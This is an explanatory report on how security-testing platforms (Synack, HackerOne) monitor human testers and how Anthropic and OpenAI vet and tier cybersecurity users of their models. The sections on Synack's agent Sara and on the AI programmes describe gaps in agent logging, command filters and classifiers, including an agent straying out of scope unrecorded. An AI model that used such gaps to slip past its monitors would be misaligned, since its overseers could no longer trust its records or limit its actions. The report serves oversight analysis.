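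Even a complete and readable network record shows only what a researcher sent and received, so anyone reviewing it has to infer the researcher's purpose. A researcher who downloads five customer records to prove that a database is exposed sends much the same requests as a thief taking a sample. Downloading all 10,000 would be more suspicious, particularly if the rules allowed only a few, but it could still be an accident.

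The record also misses analysis that happens elsewhere. Researchers often study a piece of software at length before they attack a system that uses it. If they do this outside the gateway, only the finished exploit might pass through it, and the record would show a successful attack but little of the work behind it. This isn't improper, but it means Synack can't use a researcher's traffic to reconstruct everything they know.

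The workspace can keep files from leaving, but researchers still remember what they learn. After a test they may know how the client arranges its network, which products it runs and how any flaw they found works. If the flaw is in the client's own code, fixing it quickly makes most of that knowledge useless. If it is in a product that thousands of companies use, the knowledge stays dangerous until they have all installed a fix.

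### What HackerOne's Gateway has in common

HackerOne sells a similar product, Gateway, as an add-on for organisations that run testing programmes on its platform. Like Synack's gateway, it sends testers' traffic through known addresses, keeps logs and lets the client cut off access. The table compares the two products as the companies describe them.

| Feature | Synack | HackerOne Gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
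| Who has to use it | All Red Team researchers | Testers in programmes that require it |
| Known source addresses | Yes | Yes |
| What it records | Full packet capture | Packet data in the older version, traffic headers in version 2 |
| Whom a client can pause | Everyone on a test | Everyone on a programme, or one researcher |
| Where the tools run | Synack-owned desktop | Tester's own machine, or an optional virtual machine |
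| When it deletes data | On request | One year after the programme ends |

HackerOne says in its guide to the older version that it captures all the packet data testers generate on a programme. For version 2, it mentions only traffic headers, which describe where a message is going and what kind it is. A header may show that a researcher requested a page of customer records, but it doesn't contain the records. Synack's full capture would be better evidence of exactly what data someone took, but it would also leave the company with a second copy of that data.

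HackerOne is more open about how its product handles encryption. Bozdemir and Collins say in *Introducing HackerOne Gateway Internal Network Testing* that the gateway decrypts traffic for logging. According to HackerOne's *Gateway Traffic Logs*, the logs contain each request's full web address, the time, an email alias for the user and whether the gateway allowed or blocked the request. So the gateway can block requests as well as record them. Synack doesn't claim in its data sheet that LaunchPoint blocks individual requests from human researchers.

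However, a gateway can carry all of a researcher's traffic without being able to read all of it. HackerOne builds Gateway on software from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's *TLS decryption* warns that some applications fail when its software decrypts their traffic. An organisation can exempt those applications, but it can then no longer log or block web requests to them.

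The older HackerOne documentation also describes a full tunnel, which sends all traffic from the tester's computer through the gateway, and a split tunnel, which sends only traffic for in-scope targets. Gateway now uses a split tunnel, and HackerOne's *Gateway FAQs* states that it logs only testers' activity on in-scope targets and doesn't log keystrokes. This keeps personal browsing out of the logs, but the logs can't show whether a tester attacked somebody else.

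Synack's workspace offers a way around this trade-off. Because the desktop exists only for testing, the company could record everything the desktop sends without capturing the researcher's own browsing. Synack doesn't say in the data sheet whether its tunnel is full or split, so it is unclear how far the company uses this option.

Logs can also lag behind events. HackerOne says the latest activity can take up to 20 minutes to appear on a client's screen, or usually three to four minutes if the client has the logs sent to its own storage. That is fast enough for a same-day investigation, but a script can copy a large database in a few minutes, so someone reading the logs would often find out after the fact. Once the client decides to cut off a tester, doing so takes only seconds.

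HackerOne keeps captured data for a year after a programme ends, and the client may keep its own copy for compliance and audits. The company uses the data only to fix technical problems, respond to incidents, produce statistics and improve its services. Of these, only incident response has much to do with misconduct, and it starts only after someone suspects something has gone wrong.

The clearest difference between the two companies is the workspace. HackerOne offers a virtual machine loaded with testing tools for work on internal networks, but its *Gateway Internal Network Testing* states that testers can instead run tools on their own computers and send the traffic through the tunnel. HackerOne recommends giving testers as much flexibility as is practical because it expects better results. Synack gives up some of that flexibility to keep clients' data on machines it owns. Synack therefore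 differs from HackerOne more in its containment and its requirement that all its researchers use the system than in the recording for which LaunchPoint is best known.

### Whether Sara takes the same route

Synack now also tests systems with an AI agent called Sara, short for Synack Autonomous Red Agent. Synack made Sara generally available in May 2026, after early deployments. Synack's data sheet *Sara Pentest* describes the process. Sara scans the targets, plans possible attacks and tries them. A separate verification agent repeats each apparent success, and human experts review the findings before the client gets a report. Sara's part takes hours, and the client has results in two to three days.

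Synack hasn't made clear whether Sara's attacks pass through LaunchPoint. Neither the Sara data sheet nor Synack's product page, *AI Pentesting for Continuous Security Validation*, mentions the gateway or packet capture. In its 2023 data sheet, Synack promises a known address range for "all testing and scanning activities", but that data sheet predates Sara and describes human researchers signing in to a VPN.

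It is reasonable to expect Sara to share some infrastructure with Synack's human tests, because Synack sells both through the same platform and a client's firewall would block an unknown AI attacker as readily as an unknown human one. Synack's *Evaluating Enterprise-Grade Guardrails For Your Agentic AI Pentesting Solution* (Russell, 2026) suggests that buyers ask any seller of AI testing about similar controls, such as a pause button, detailed real-time logs and a record of which assets the agent has tested. Russell writes that many of these questions were "top of mind" when Synack built Sara, but this doesn't establish that Sara has each of these controls or that LaunchPoint provides them.

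The controls Synack does describe for Sara are more preventive than those for its researchers. Russell says Sara can't leave the approved addresses and applications, or upload client-related content to outside systems. If it breaks into a server, it may prove the flaw is real but not explore further. Filters also check its commands before they run and block those with dangerous patterns, such as instructions to delete database tables or wipe system folders.

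Synack can do this because it runs the agent, so it can inspect each command before it runs. With a human, it mostly sees what the person's tools have already sent. The filter still catches only commands that match its patterns. A web request that deletes an account in a client's application could do lasting damage without resembling any command on the list.

Synack's general advice on AI testing is stricter than its description of Sara. *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* calls for an emergency stop, human approval of high-risk actions, network filters that keep the agent in scope, and an unalterable log of every decision and the reason for it. These are features buyers should want, not a reliable guide to how Sara works. For example, the article describes an agent that fails to guess a password by brute force and switches to another kind of password attack,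 but Russell says Sara isn't allowed to brute-force passwords.

Russell says that Sara's design makes every action "traceable". Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, writes that Synack backs up findings with screenshots or video, request-response pairs and a record of who has handled the evidence. This should let a client verify a reported flaw. But it doesn't cover the many actions that led to no finding, and an agent might stray out of scope during one of those.

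A separate gateway would help even if Sara keeps its own thorough logs. If the software that controls the agent also writes the log, one fault could cause a bad action and leave it out of the record. A gateway records what crossed the network, whatever the agent's software reports. It would also let clients check Sara's work by the same means Synack promises for human tests. A client could settle part of the question by asking Synack whether Sara attacks from the LaunchPoint address range and whether clients can see the packet capture.

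## Evidence on whether vetting and recording prevent misuse

There appears to be no public figure for how often Synack's researchers misuse their access, and no public independent audit of their conduct. Synack doesn't publish how many researchers it has removed or why, how many have attacked systems outside the scope, or whether any have stolen a client's data. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the vetting works, because they can't compare the rate of misuse among Synack's researchers with the rate among unvetted ones.

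The lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Synack keeps clients' security flaws confidential, and neither the company nor its clients have much reason to publicise a theft.

A count of removals would be a limited measure of misuse, because platforms expel people for many reasons. Under the penalty scale published by Bugcrowd, a rival platform, researchers get points for breaking rules, with a temporary suspension at four points and a ban at five. CyberScoop reported that Bugcrowd shut down Adrian Bednarek's account after he told a reporter about an unfixed flaw in the password manager LastPass. This broke the platform's disclosure rules, but it is very different from stealing a client's files. Useful figures would include the reason for each removal and the number of active researchers.

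One public dispute involved a Synack researcher, though not his work for Synack. In 2015 Wes Wineberg broke into an Instagram server while taking part in a bug bounty run by Instagram's owner, Facebook. According to SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack*, he then used keys he had found to reach Instagram's cloud storage, which held source code and other secrets. Facebook accused him of going "far beyond the guidelines of our program". Wineberg said he had followed the programme's terms and had asked for clarification but received none. He deleted the data at Facebook's request.

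Facebook's security chief contacted Kaplan, believing that Wineberg was working for Synack. Synack replied that Facebook wasn't a customer and that Wineberg, "a well-respected independent contractor", hadn't acted on its behalf. Hackett's article in Fortune (2020) shows that Wineberg was still working through Synack five years later. The dispute shows that experienced people can disagree about whether a download was research or misuse, so any count of misconduct depends on who is counting. It isn't evidence that anyone misused Synack's access.

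### What government approval covers

Synack's best outside endorsement is its authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that FedRAMP standardises security assessments and continuous monitoring across government. A provider goes through the process once and other agencies can reuse the results, according to Synack's *Pentesting in a FedRAMP Moderate Environment*. In January 2024 Synack announced that it had gained authorisation at the Moderate level, sponsored by the Department of Health and Human Services. It had put 325 security controls in place and undergone "extensive third-party vetting of its security infrastructure".

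The FedRAMP assessment is better evidence than Synack's sales material because outsiders examined the company's systems. It should make buyers more confident that an intruder can't easily break into Synack's portal and steal a list of their unfixed flaws. FedRAMP draws its controls from a NIST catalogue that also covers staff screening and log reviews, so the assessors may have checked some of Synack's procedures for those too. But they would have checked whether Synack had a control and operated it as described, which doesn't show how many of the people it screened later stole something. The "continuous monitoring" that FedRAMP requires concerns the security of the cloud service and doesn't mean that anybody is watching the researchers.

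FedRAMP has since replaced its levels with classes A to D, and Moderate has become Class C. FedRAMP describes the classes on its marketplace as "reflecting documentation and ongoing reporting requirements". Elevate Consult, a consultancy, says they indicate how much assessment material a provider supplies and don't rate its overall security. TechIntelPro reports that Bugcrowd also has Moderate authorisation, although it admits researchers by its own rules. A buyer therefore can't use the status to judge whether Synack or Bugcrowd vets people better.

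HHS's *Third Party Websites and Applications Privacy Impact Assessment* (2019) doesn't address the risk that Synack's researchers might misuse what they find. HHS noted that Synack's reports might occasionally include personal information, such as images of Social Security numbers exposed in the systems under test. The protections it listed were encryption, two-factor login and limits on which officials could see each report. These protect data in the portal, but they don't stop a researcher who saw the numbers first from keeping a copy. When asked on the form what other privacy risks exist, HHS answered "Not applicable". It may have considered dishonest researchers elsewhere.

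Synack counts the US Army, the Air Force and the Internal Revenue Service among its clients. Synack's *Security Testing Platform for Public Sector* also advertises testing in isolated environments for defence and intelligence agencies. Such buyers can ask for information that Synack doesn't publish, and they would probably leave if they learned of a serious theft. Their use of Synack is therefore modest evidence that researchers don't often misbehave in ways that clients notice, but much weaker evidence about theft that nobody has noticed.

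### Insiders who passed the checks

With no figures from Synack, the next best evidence comes from other security firms whose trusted staff turned out to be dishonest. Peter Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, so a government had almost certainly vetted him. He later became general manager of Trenchant, which sells exploits to the US government and its allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to charges over the theft of eight exploit components, which he had sold to a Russian broker. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

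Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive, moved it to his own computer and removed identifying details before sending it, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He started selling in April 2022. Trenchant did not learn until October 2024 that some of its tools had leaked, and it then had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the network, except that a former employee had improperly used an isolated device to go online.

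Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the FBI had alerted the company to the leak. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity and logs on the network. When agents confronted him in August 2025, they had receipts for cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. Trenchant's logs didn't prevent the thefts, and they may not have identified him either, since the evidence agents showed him seems to have come mostly from the sales.

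Williams joined one of Trenchant's predecessors in 2016 and told the court that his depression and anxiety began in 2020. He also cited money troubles, although he earned more than $775,000 in 2024. If stress contributed, a check in 2016 could not have found it. His salary casts some doubt on the idea that people with a lot to lose will not misuse their access.

In another case, three people who helped companies recover from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) were also carrying out ransomware attacks. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with attackers on victims' behalf. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three attacked several American organisations in 2023 and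 extorted about $1.2 million from one. They had agreed to give the ransomware's operators 20% of any payment. Goldberg and Martin each received a four-year sentence in April 2026.

Martino also sold attackers confidential information about the negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He received 70 months in prison. The five clients paid a combined $75.3 million between April and September 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

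DigitalMint says that it had background checks and compliance procedures. Yet court records show that Martino was already committing crimes when the company hired him in 2022, so any checks it made missed this. DigitalMint could also see his official negotiations, but they looked like ordinary bargaining. In one of them, he offered $1 million on behalf of a hospitality company and called it "a very serious offer". An accomplice rejected it on Martino's instructions, and the hospitality company ended up paying nearly $16.5 million. Those instructions would have exposed Martino, but he sent them through a channel that DigitalMint couldn't see.

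According to CyberScoop, DigitalMint suspended Martino's access on April 3, 2025, when the Justice Department told the company it was investigating him, and fired him the next day. He had begun betraying clients about two years earlier.

HackerOne's logs were more useful in 2022, when one of its employees misused their access. The employee had passed whatever checks HackerOne made on new staff and could read researchers' reports of flaws. Using another identity, the employee reported some of these flaws to HackerOne's customers, hoping to collect the bounties. According to The Stack, the employee had access for 80 days, from April 4 to June 23, and contacted seven customers.

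A customer alerted HackerOne after receiving an intimidating message about a flaw that closely resembled one already reported. HackerOne identified the employee responsible and cut off their access in under 24 hours, according to its incident report, which Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes at length. Security Affairs explains that the access logs showed only one employee had opened every affected report. HackerOne credited its logging for the speed of the investigation, but it also announced plans to add staff and software that would flag unusual access. This suggests that nobody had been checking the logs for misuse before the customer complained.

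In all of these cases an outsider alerted the employer. A company that catches a thief on the first day may never go to court or tell anyone, so the public cases overrepresent failures of internal monitoring. They don't show that such monitoring never works, and they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

These cases do show ways around controls like Synack's. The managed workspace should make Williams's method harder, since a researcher can't plug a portable drive into a remote desktop in Google's cloud. Martino's method would still work, because a researcher could describe a client's flaw to a criminal from their own phone. Williams and the HackerOne employee were company insiders, with wider access than a freelance tester would normally have. Synack's own staff receive flaw reports from many clients, and vetting freelancers wouldn't stop a dishonest employee.

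### Whether monitoring deters people

The best evidence on deterrence comes from workplaces that have little to do with hacking. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees of a large medical centre whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening a patient's record without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had identified the access and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning. During the seven-month study, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened a record without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

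The system logged both groups, so logging alone can't explain the difference. It seems to have mattered that employees learned somebody had noticed. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large effect, but there are reasons for caution. The paper says that the centre chose whom to warn at random, yet it calls the trial nonrandomised, so it is unclear how comparable the groups were. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. Also, 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the first, which looks more like curiosity about an acquaintance than theft for profit.

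*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) examined theft for profit by waiters at 392 American restaurants from five chains. The restaurants installed software to detect thefts such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The vendor's travel schedule largely determined when each restaurant got the software, so the study could compare the change at restaurants that had just installed it with the change over the same period at those still waiting.

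*Cleaning House* studied restaurants whose tills already recorded orders and sales. New software picked out the most suspicious transactions and sent managers a weekly report. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. The published version of the paper kept the conclusion that most of the reduction came from existing staff changing their behaviour.

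The study can't show how much theft continued by methods the software didn't recognise. Revenue rose by about 7%, which could mean that hidden theft fell too, or that waiters worked harder for tips to make up for what they could no longer steal. Even the theft that the software could identify mostly continued, falling by an average of 22%.

Surveys give weaker support. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 responses from staff at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy rules, though people who intend to follow a rule may still break it.

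The two field studies suggest that employers deter misconduct by reviewing their records and acting on them, and that just keeping records, such as Synack's packet captures, deters much less. However, the studies mostly concern small offences that involved little planning. A warning email is unlikely to stop someone as determined as Williams, who knew that the FBI was investigating the thefts when he sold his last exploit in June 2025, days before he met its agents.

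### What a clean record would prove

Synack hasn't published how many cases of misuse it detects in a year. Even if it had detected none among 1,500 researchers over a full year, that would prove little.

Let p be the probability that a researcher misuses their access in a given year. If all researchers have the same p and act independently, the probability of no incidents among 1,500 of them is (1 − p)^1,500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

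(1 − p)^1,500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2% a year

At a rate of 0.2%, Synack would expect three incidents a year and have only about a 5% chance of seeing none. A higher rate would make a year with no incidents even less likely. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

This calculation assumes that Synack detects every incident. If it detects only half, a clean year among 1,500 researchers provides as much evidence as full detection would among 750:

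p ≈ 3 ÷ (1,500 × 0.5) = 0.4% a year

The table applies these bounds to an access programme with 10,000 users and adds a case in which the company detects only a tenth of incidents.

| Share of incidents detected | Upper bound per user per year | Upper bound for 10,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.2% | 20 incidents a year |
| Half | 0.4% | 40 incidents a year |
| One in ten | 2% | 200 incidents a year |

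These are the highest rates reasonably consistent with a clean year, and the true rate could be much lower or even zero. Twenty incidents a year would be a nuisance if each involved someone looking at a page outside their scope, but a disaster if each involved someone selling exploits like those Williams stole.

A longer clean record would be stronger evidence. Ten clean years with 1,500 researchers would lower each bound to a tenth of the figure in the table, or two incidents a year among 10,000 users if the company detected everything. Synack has operated for more than ten years, but it had only "hundreds" of researchers in 2014, so its first decade amounts to fewer than 15,000 researcher-years. Recent clean years are also weaker evidence than older ones, because misuse can take a long time to surface. A Synack researcher who started selling clients' data last year and stayed hidden as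 long as Williams did would not have been caught yet.

The bound also applies to another programme only if its users resemble Synack's and have similar opportunities for misuse. A professional who uses an exploit-capable AI tool all day would have many more opportunities in a year than a part-time Synack researcher, so the risk per user could be higher even if both were equally honest.

The bound depends as much on the share of incidents detected as on the number of researchers, and Synack could estimate that share by experiment. After its 2022 incident, HackerOne said it was planning simulations to test how well it could resist insider threats. Synack could ask a few trusted researchers to copy fake customer records during tests, without warning the staff who review the traffic, and count how many attempts the staff caught. Real thieves would probably conceal the copying better than these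 volunteers, so the experiment would probably overestimate the share detected.

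## How Anthropic and OpenAI admit and monitor security users

Anthropic and OpenAI sort security professionals into tiers and loosen a model's restrictions further for those who prove more about themselves. Because the companies run the models, they can record requests and decide which to answer. But neither company describes a gateway or workspace like Synack's, and both leave most control over users' computers and networks to the users' employers.

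### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It considered this new model better at finding and exploiting flaws than nearly any human. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

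Other security professionals could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes as a free programme for the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access and didn't include Mythos. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's hacking abilities. It planned to offer models of that class to many more organisations through the verification programme.

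Anthropic did so on October 6, when it merged the two schemes. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The count comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. This is good evidence that the access helped defenders, but it doesn't measure misuse.

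The new programme has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
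| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of testing experience | Also authority to test critical systems, and a reason why Red Team Access isn't enough |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

All three tiers include the same models, currently Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but differ in how much the safety classifiers allow. The first two tiers may be hard to separate in practice. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation" and Red Team Access covers exploit development, but confirming that a server has the React flaw may well require a working exploit.

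Anthropic bans some activity in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule will catch only careless criminals, because a ransomware gang could ask for help breaking into a server without mentioning what it plans to do afterwards.

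### What applicants to Anthropic have to prove

Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic doesn't list a skill test, background check or interview for this tier. Defense Access therefore mainly covers identity, one of the four things that Synack's checks might show about an applicant.

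Red Team Access requires much more, and the evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit in the catalogue for discovering a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST's

A smaller firm that has none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

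In-house teams have to show that their organisation takes security seriously, for example with a current certificate from a security audit or evidence that it has run a paid bug bounty for at least 12 months. They also name the testing team and its lead, estimate the team's size, and offer some proof of skill. Both in-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, so Anthropic would still have to trust the team to keep it each time.

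Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes a firm's credentials harder to invent, but they are still mostly evidence of competence. A catalogue credit also suggests that the firm disclosed at least one flaw properly, much like the reports that can earn a researcher an invitation from Synack.

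The evidence also concerns the firm more than its staff. A small firm can qualify on the certificates of two testers and then add colleagues from the team named in its application, up to a limit of 75 users. Anthropic relies on the firm to have checked those colleagues, whereas Synack examines each researcher.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's guide gave several reasons for turning an organisation down, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Synack gives priority to testers from certain military and government jobs, which is compatible with Anthropic's policy because a former Air Force officer may be a trustworthy tester even if Anthropic doesn't want its model used in Air Force operations.

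For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are allowed to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or the networks that banks use to transfer money, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. This should keep out organisations that want the least restricted access but don't need it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

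Glasswing members are moving into this tier without having to reapply for current models. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic vets each member of the tier jointly with the government, but it is unclear whether this vetting covered all of the roughly 200 organisations that joined under the earlier scheme. Defense Access may also cover some of these organisations' work, since Anthropic says it suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

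### Which controls Anthropic can check

An organisation that wants Red Team Access has to attest that it has six security controls in place:

- Phishing-resistant login: staff sign in with something that a fake website can't capture, such as a hardware key.
- Short-lived API keys: the organisation replaces the passwords that its programs use to reach the model at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.
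- Company-domain accounts: users have work email addresses, which the employer can shut off when they leave.
- Organisation-controlled devices: the employer manages the computers on which people use the model.
- Outbound network controls: the employer restricts what those computers can connect to.
- Background checks: the employer has screened the users.

Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which lets the employer control logins from one place, and malware protection on managed devices. For now, Defense Access requires only multi-factor login and short-lived API keys. From December 15, 2026, organisations in that tier must also use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys.

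Anthropic can enforce some of this itself. In the Claude Console, where organisations manage their use of the models, a workspace (a separate area with its own users and settings) stays inactive until it meets the requirements the Console checks. The Console is stricter about API keys than the attestation, since Red Team and Specialized workspaces must turn them off entirely. Anthropic can also see the email address on each account.

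Anthropic would have much more trouble seeing whether an employer manages its laptops, restricts their connections or screens its staff. These are the controls most like Synack's, and it doesn't mention inspecting them in its guide. An honest organisation could also overestimate how well its network rules work.

Even a true attestation may provide little protection. DigitalMint says it had background checks, so it could presumably have attested to them honestly while its negotiator was betraying clients. Still, Anthropic would have a clear reason to expel an organisation that attested falsely, and the requirement may prompt some employers to add controls they lacked.

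### Anthropic's records and human reviewers

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse. It already required this before October. At that time, an organisation that otherwise used zero data retention could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

Some organisations are now exempt from data retention for Mythos or for Claude Fable, a generally available model. These organisations can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control. Depending on the terms, an organisation under suspicion might then be able to delete the records or delay handing them over.

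Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. It says Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't yet support such reviews, and for now only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. Apparently, these organisations get the looser restrictions even though nobody stores their prompts or reviews the flags, so Anthropic has to rely on admitting the right organisations and on its automatic filters.

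For everyone else, human review may be more valuable than retention. In the hospital and restaurant studies, misconduct fell when somebody acted on the records, and the records alone had much less effect. Anthropic doesn't say in its guide how many reviewers it has, how soon they see a flag, or whether a filter still flags a verified tester's request for an exploit when it allows the request. If it doesn't, a dishonest tester's requests might be stored without anyone looking at them.

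Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It checked users' identities and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate invite-only programme. In April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work.

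GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for users with the highest level of access. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Access, has two tiers, both for authorised work only. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and controlled research into flaws. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is limited to approved organisations and a few individuals admitted as exceptions.

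Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also changes which models people can use from tier to tier:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
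| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A few organisations still have GPT-5.5-Cyber from earlier approvals, but OpenAI will remove it from its programming interface in February 2027.

Blue users can get at most the standard version of the two Astra models, which beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI seems to be matching the strictness of its checks to the strength of the model. This makes sense because a dishonest user could do more harm with a stronger model. However, OpenAI is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, so this restriction may not last.

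### How OpenAI verifies people and organisations

Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before OpenAI checks their identity, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message, and register two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a hardware key that meets the FIDO2 standard. Existing individual users had to meet these rules by October 1, 2026, or lose access.

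A hardware key holds a secret that nobody can copy off the device. When a user registers the key, it sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI confirm that the secret isn't stored on a phone or in a password manager. A thief would then need the physical key to sign in. Sharing an account also becomes more awkward, though a user can still sign in and pass the laptop to a friend. The key still gives some evidence of who uses the account after admission, which Synack's identity check doesn't.

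After securing the account, the applicant verifies their identity. As of April, this involved a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access, because OpenAI also considers risk, the intended work and how much the applicant could contribute to security.

OpenAI's identity check has failed at least once. The company corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told those users to apply again. It hasn't said on its help page how many accounts were involved, what went wrong or whether anyone misused the access. A mistake in the checking software can affect many accounts at once, whereas an error by one Synack interviewer would affect only the applicants that person saw.

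Individuals can also lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain access, they have to fix the problem and verify their identity again. This rule protects against stolen accounts but not against users who turn dishonest.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An account owner applies for Blue, or asks the organisation's OpenAI representative about Red. Persona may then run a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. Organisations that want Red must also require single sign-on.

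OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work but, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a list of acceptable proof. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a year-old testing firm with two certified employees would qualify, though the lack of a list also makes it harder for impostors to know what to prepare. OpenAI's help pages don't mention a skill test, a criminal records check or an interview, so there is no public evidence that its unpublished checks include them.

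### Approved projects, addresses and retained data

Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. Organisations that build on OpenAI's models divide their work into projects with separate keys and settings, and an owner has to turn Daybreak on for each approved project. The default project isn't eligible. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in with ChatGPT also have to switch Daybreak on before making a request. These steps keep the looser restrictions away from employees who don't need them and from customer-facing software, which Daybreak doesn't cover, but they don't control which systems an approved user attacks.

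As an extra control on GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests to the model only from internet addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole an organisation's key couldn't use it from an address outside the list. Synack also uses known addresses, but to help clients recognise attacks on their servers rather than to check where requests to a model come from.

Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which an organisation has to request separately. Projects that use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally also need Private Safety Processing. OpenAI doesn't explain how that works on its Daybreak help pages, but it evidently wants some safety checks to continue when it isn't keeping data in the usual way. OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request that appears dangerous, even from a Red user. The help pages don't mention human review of flags.

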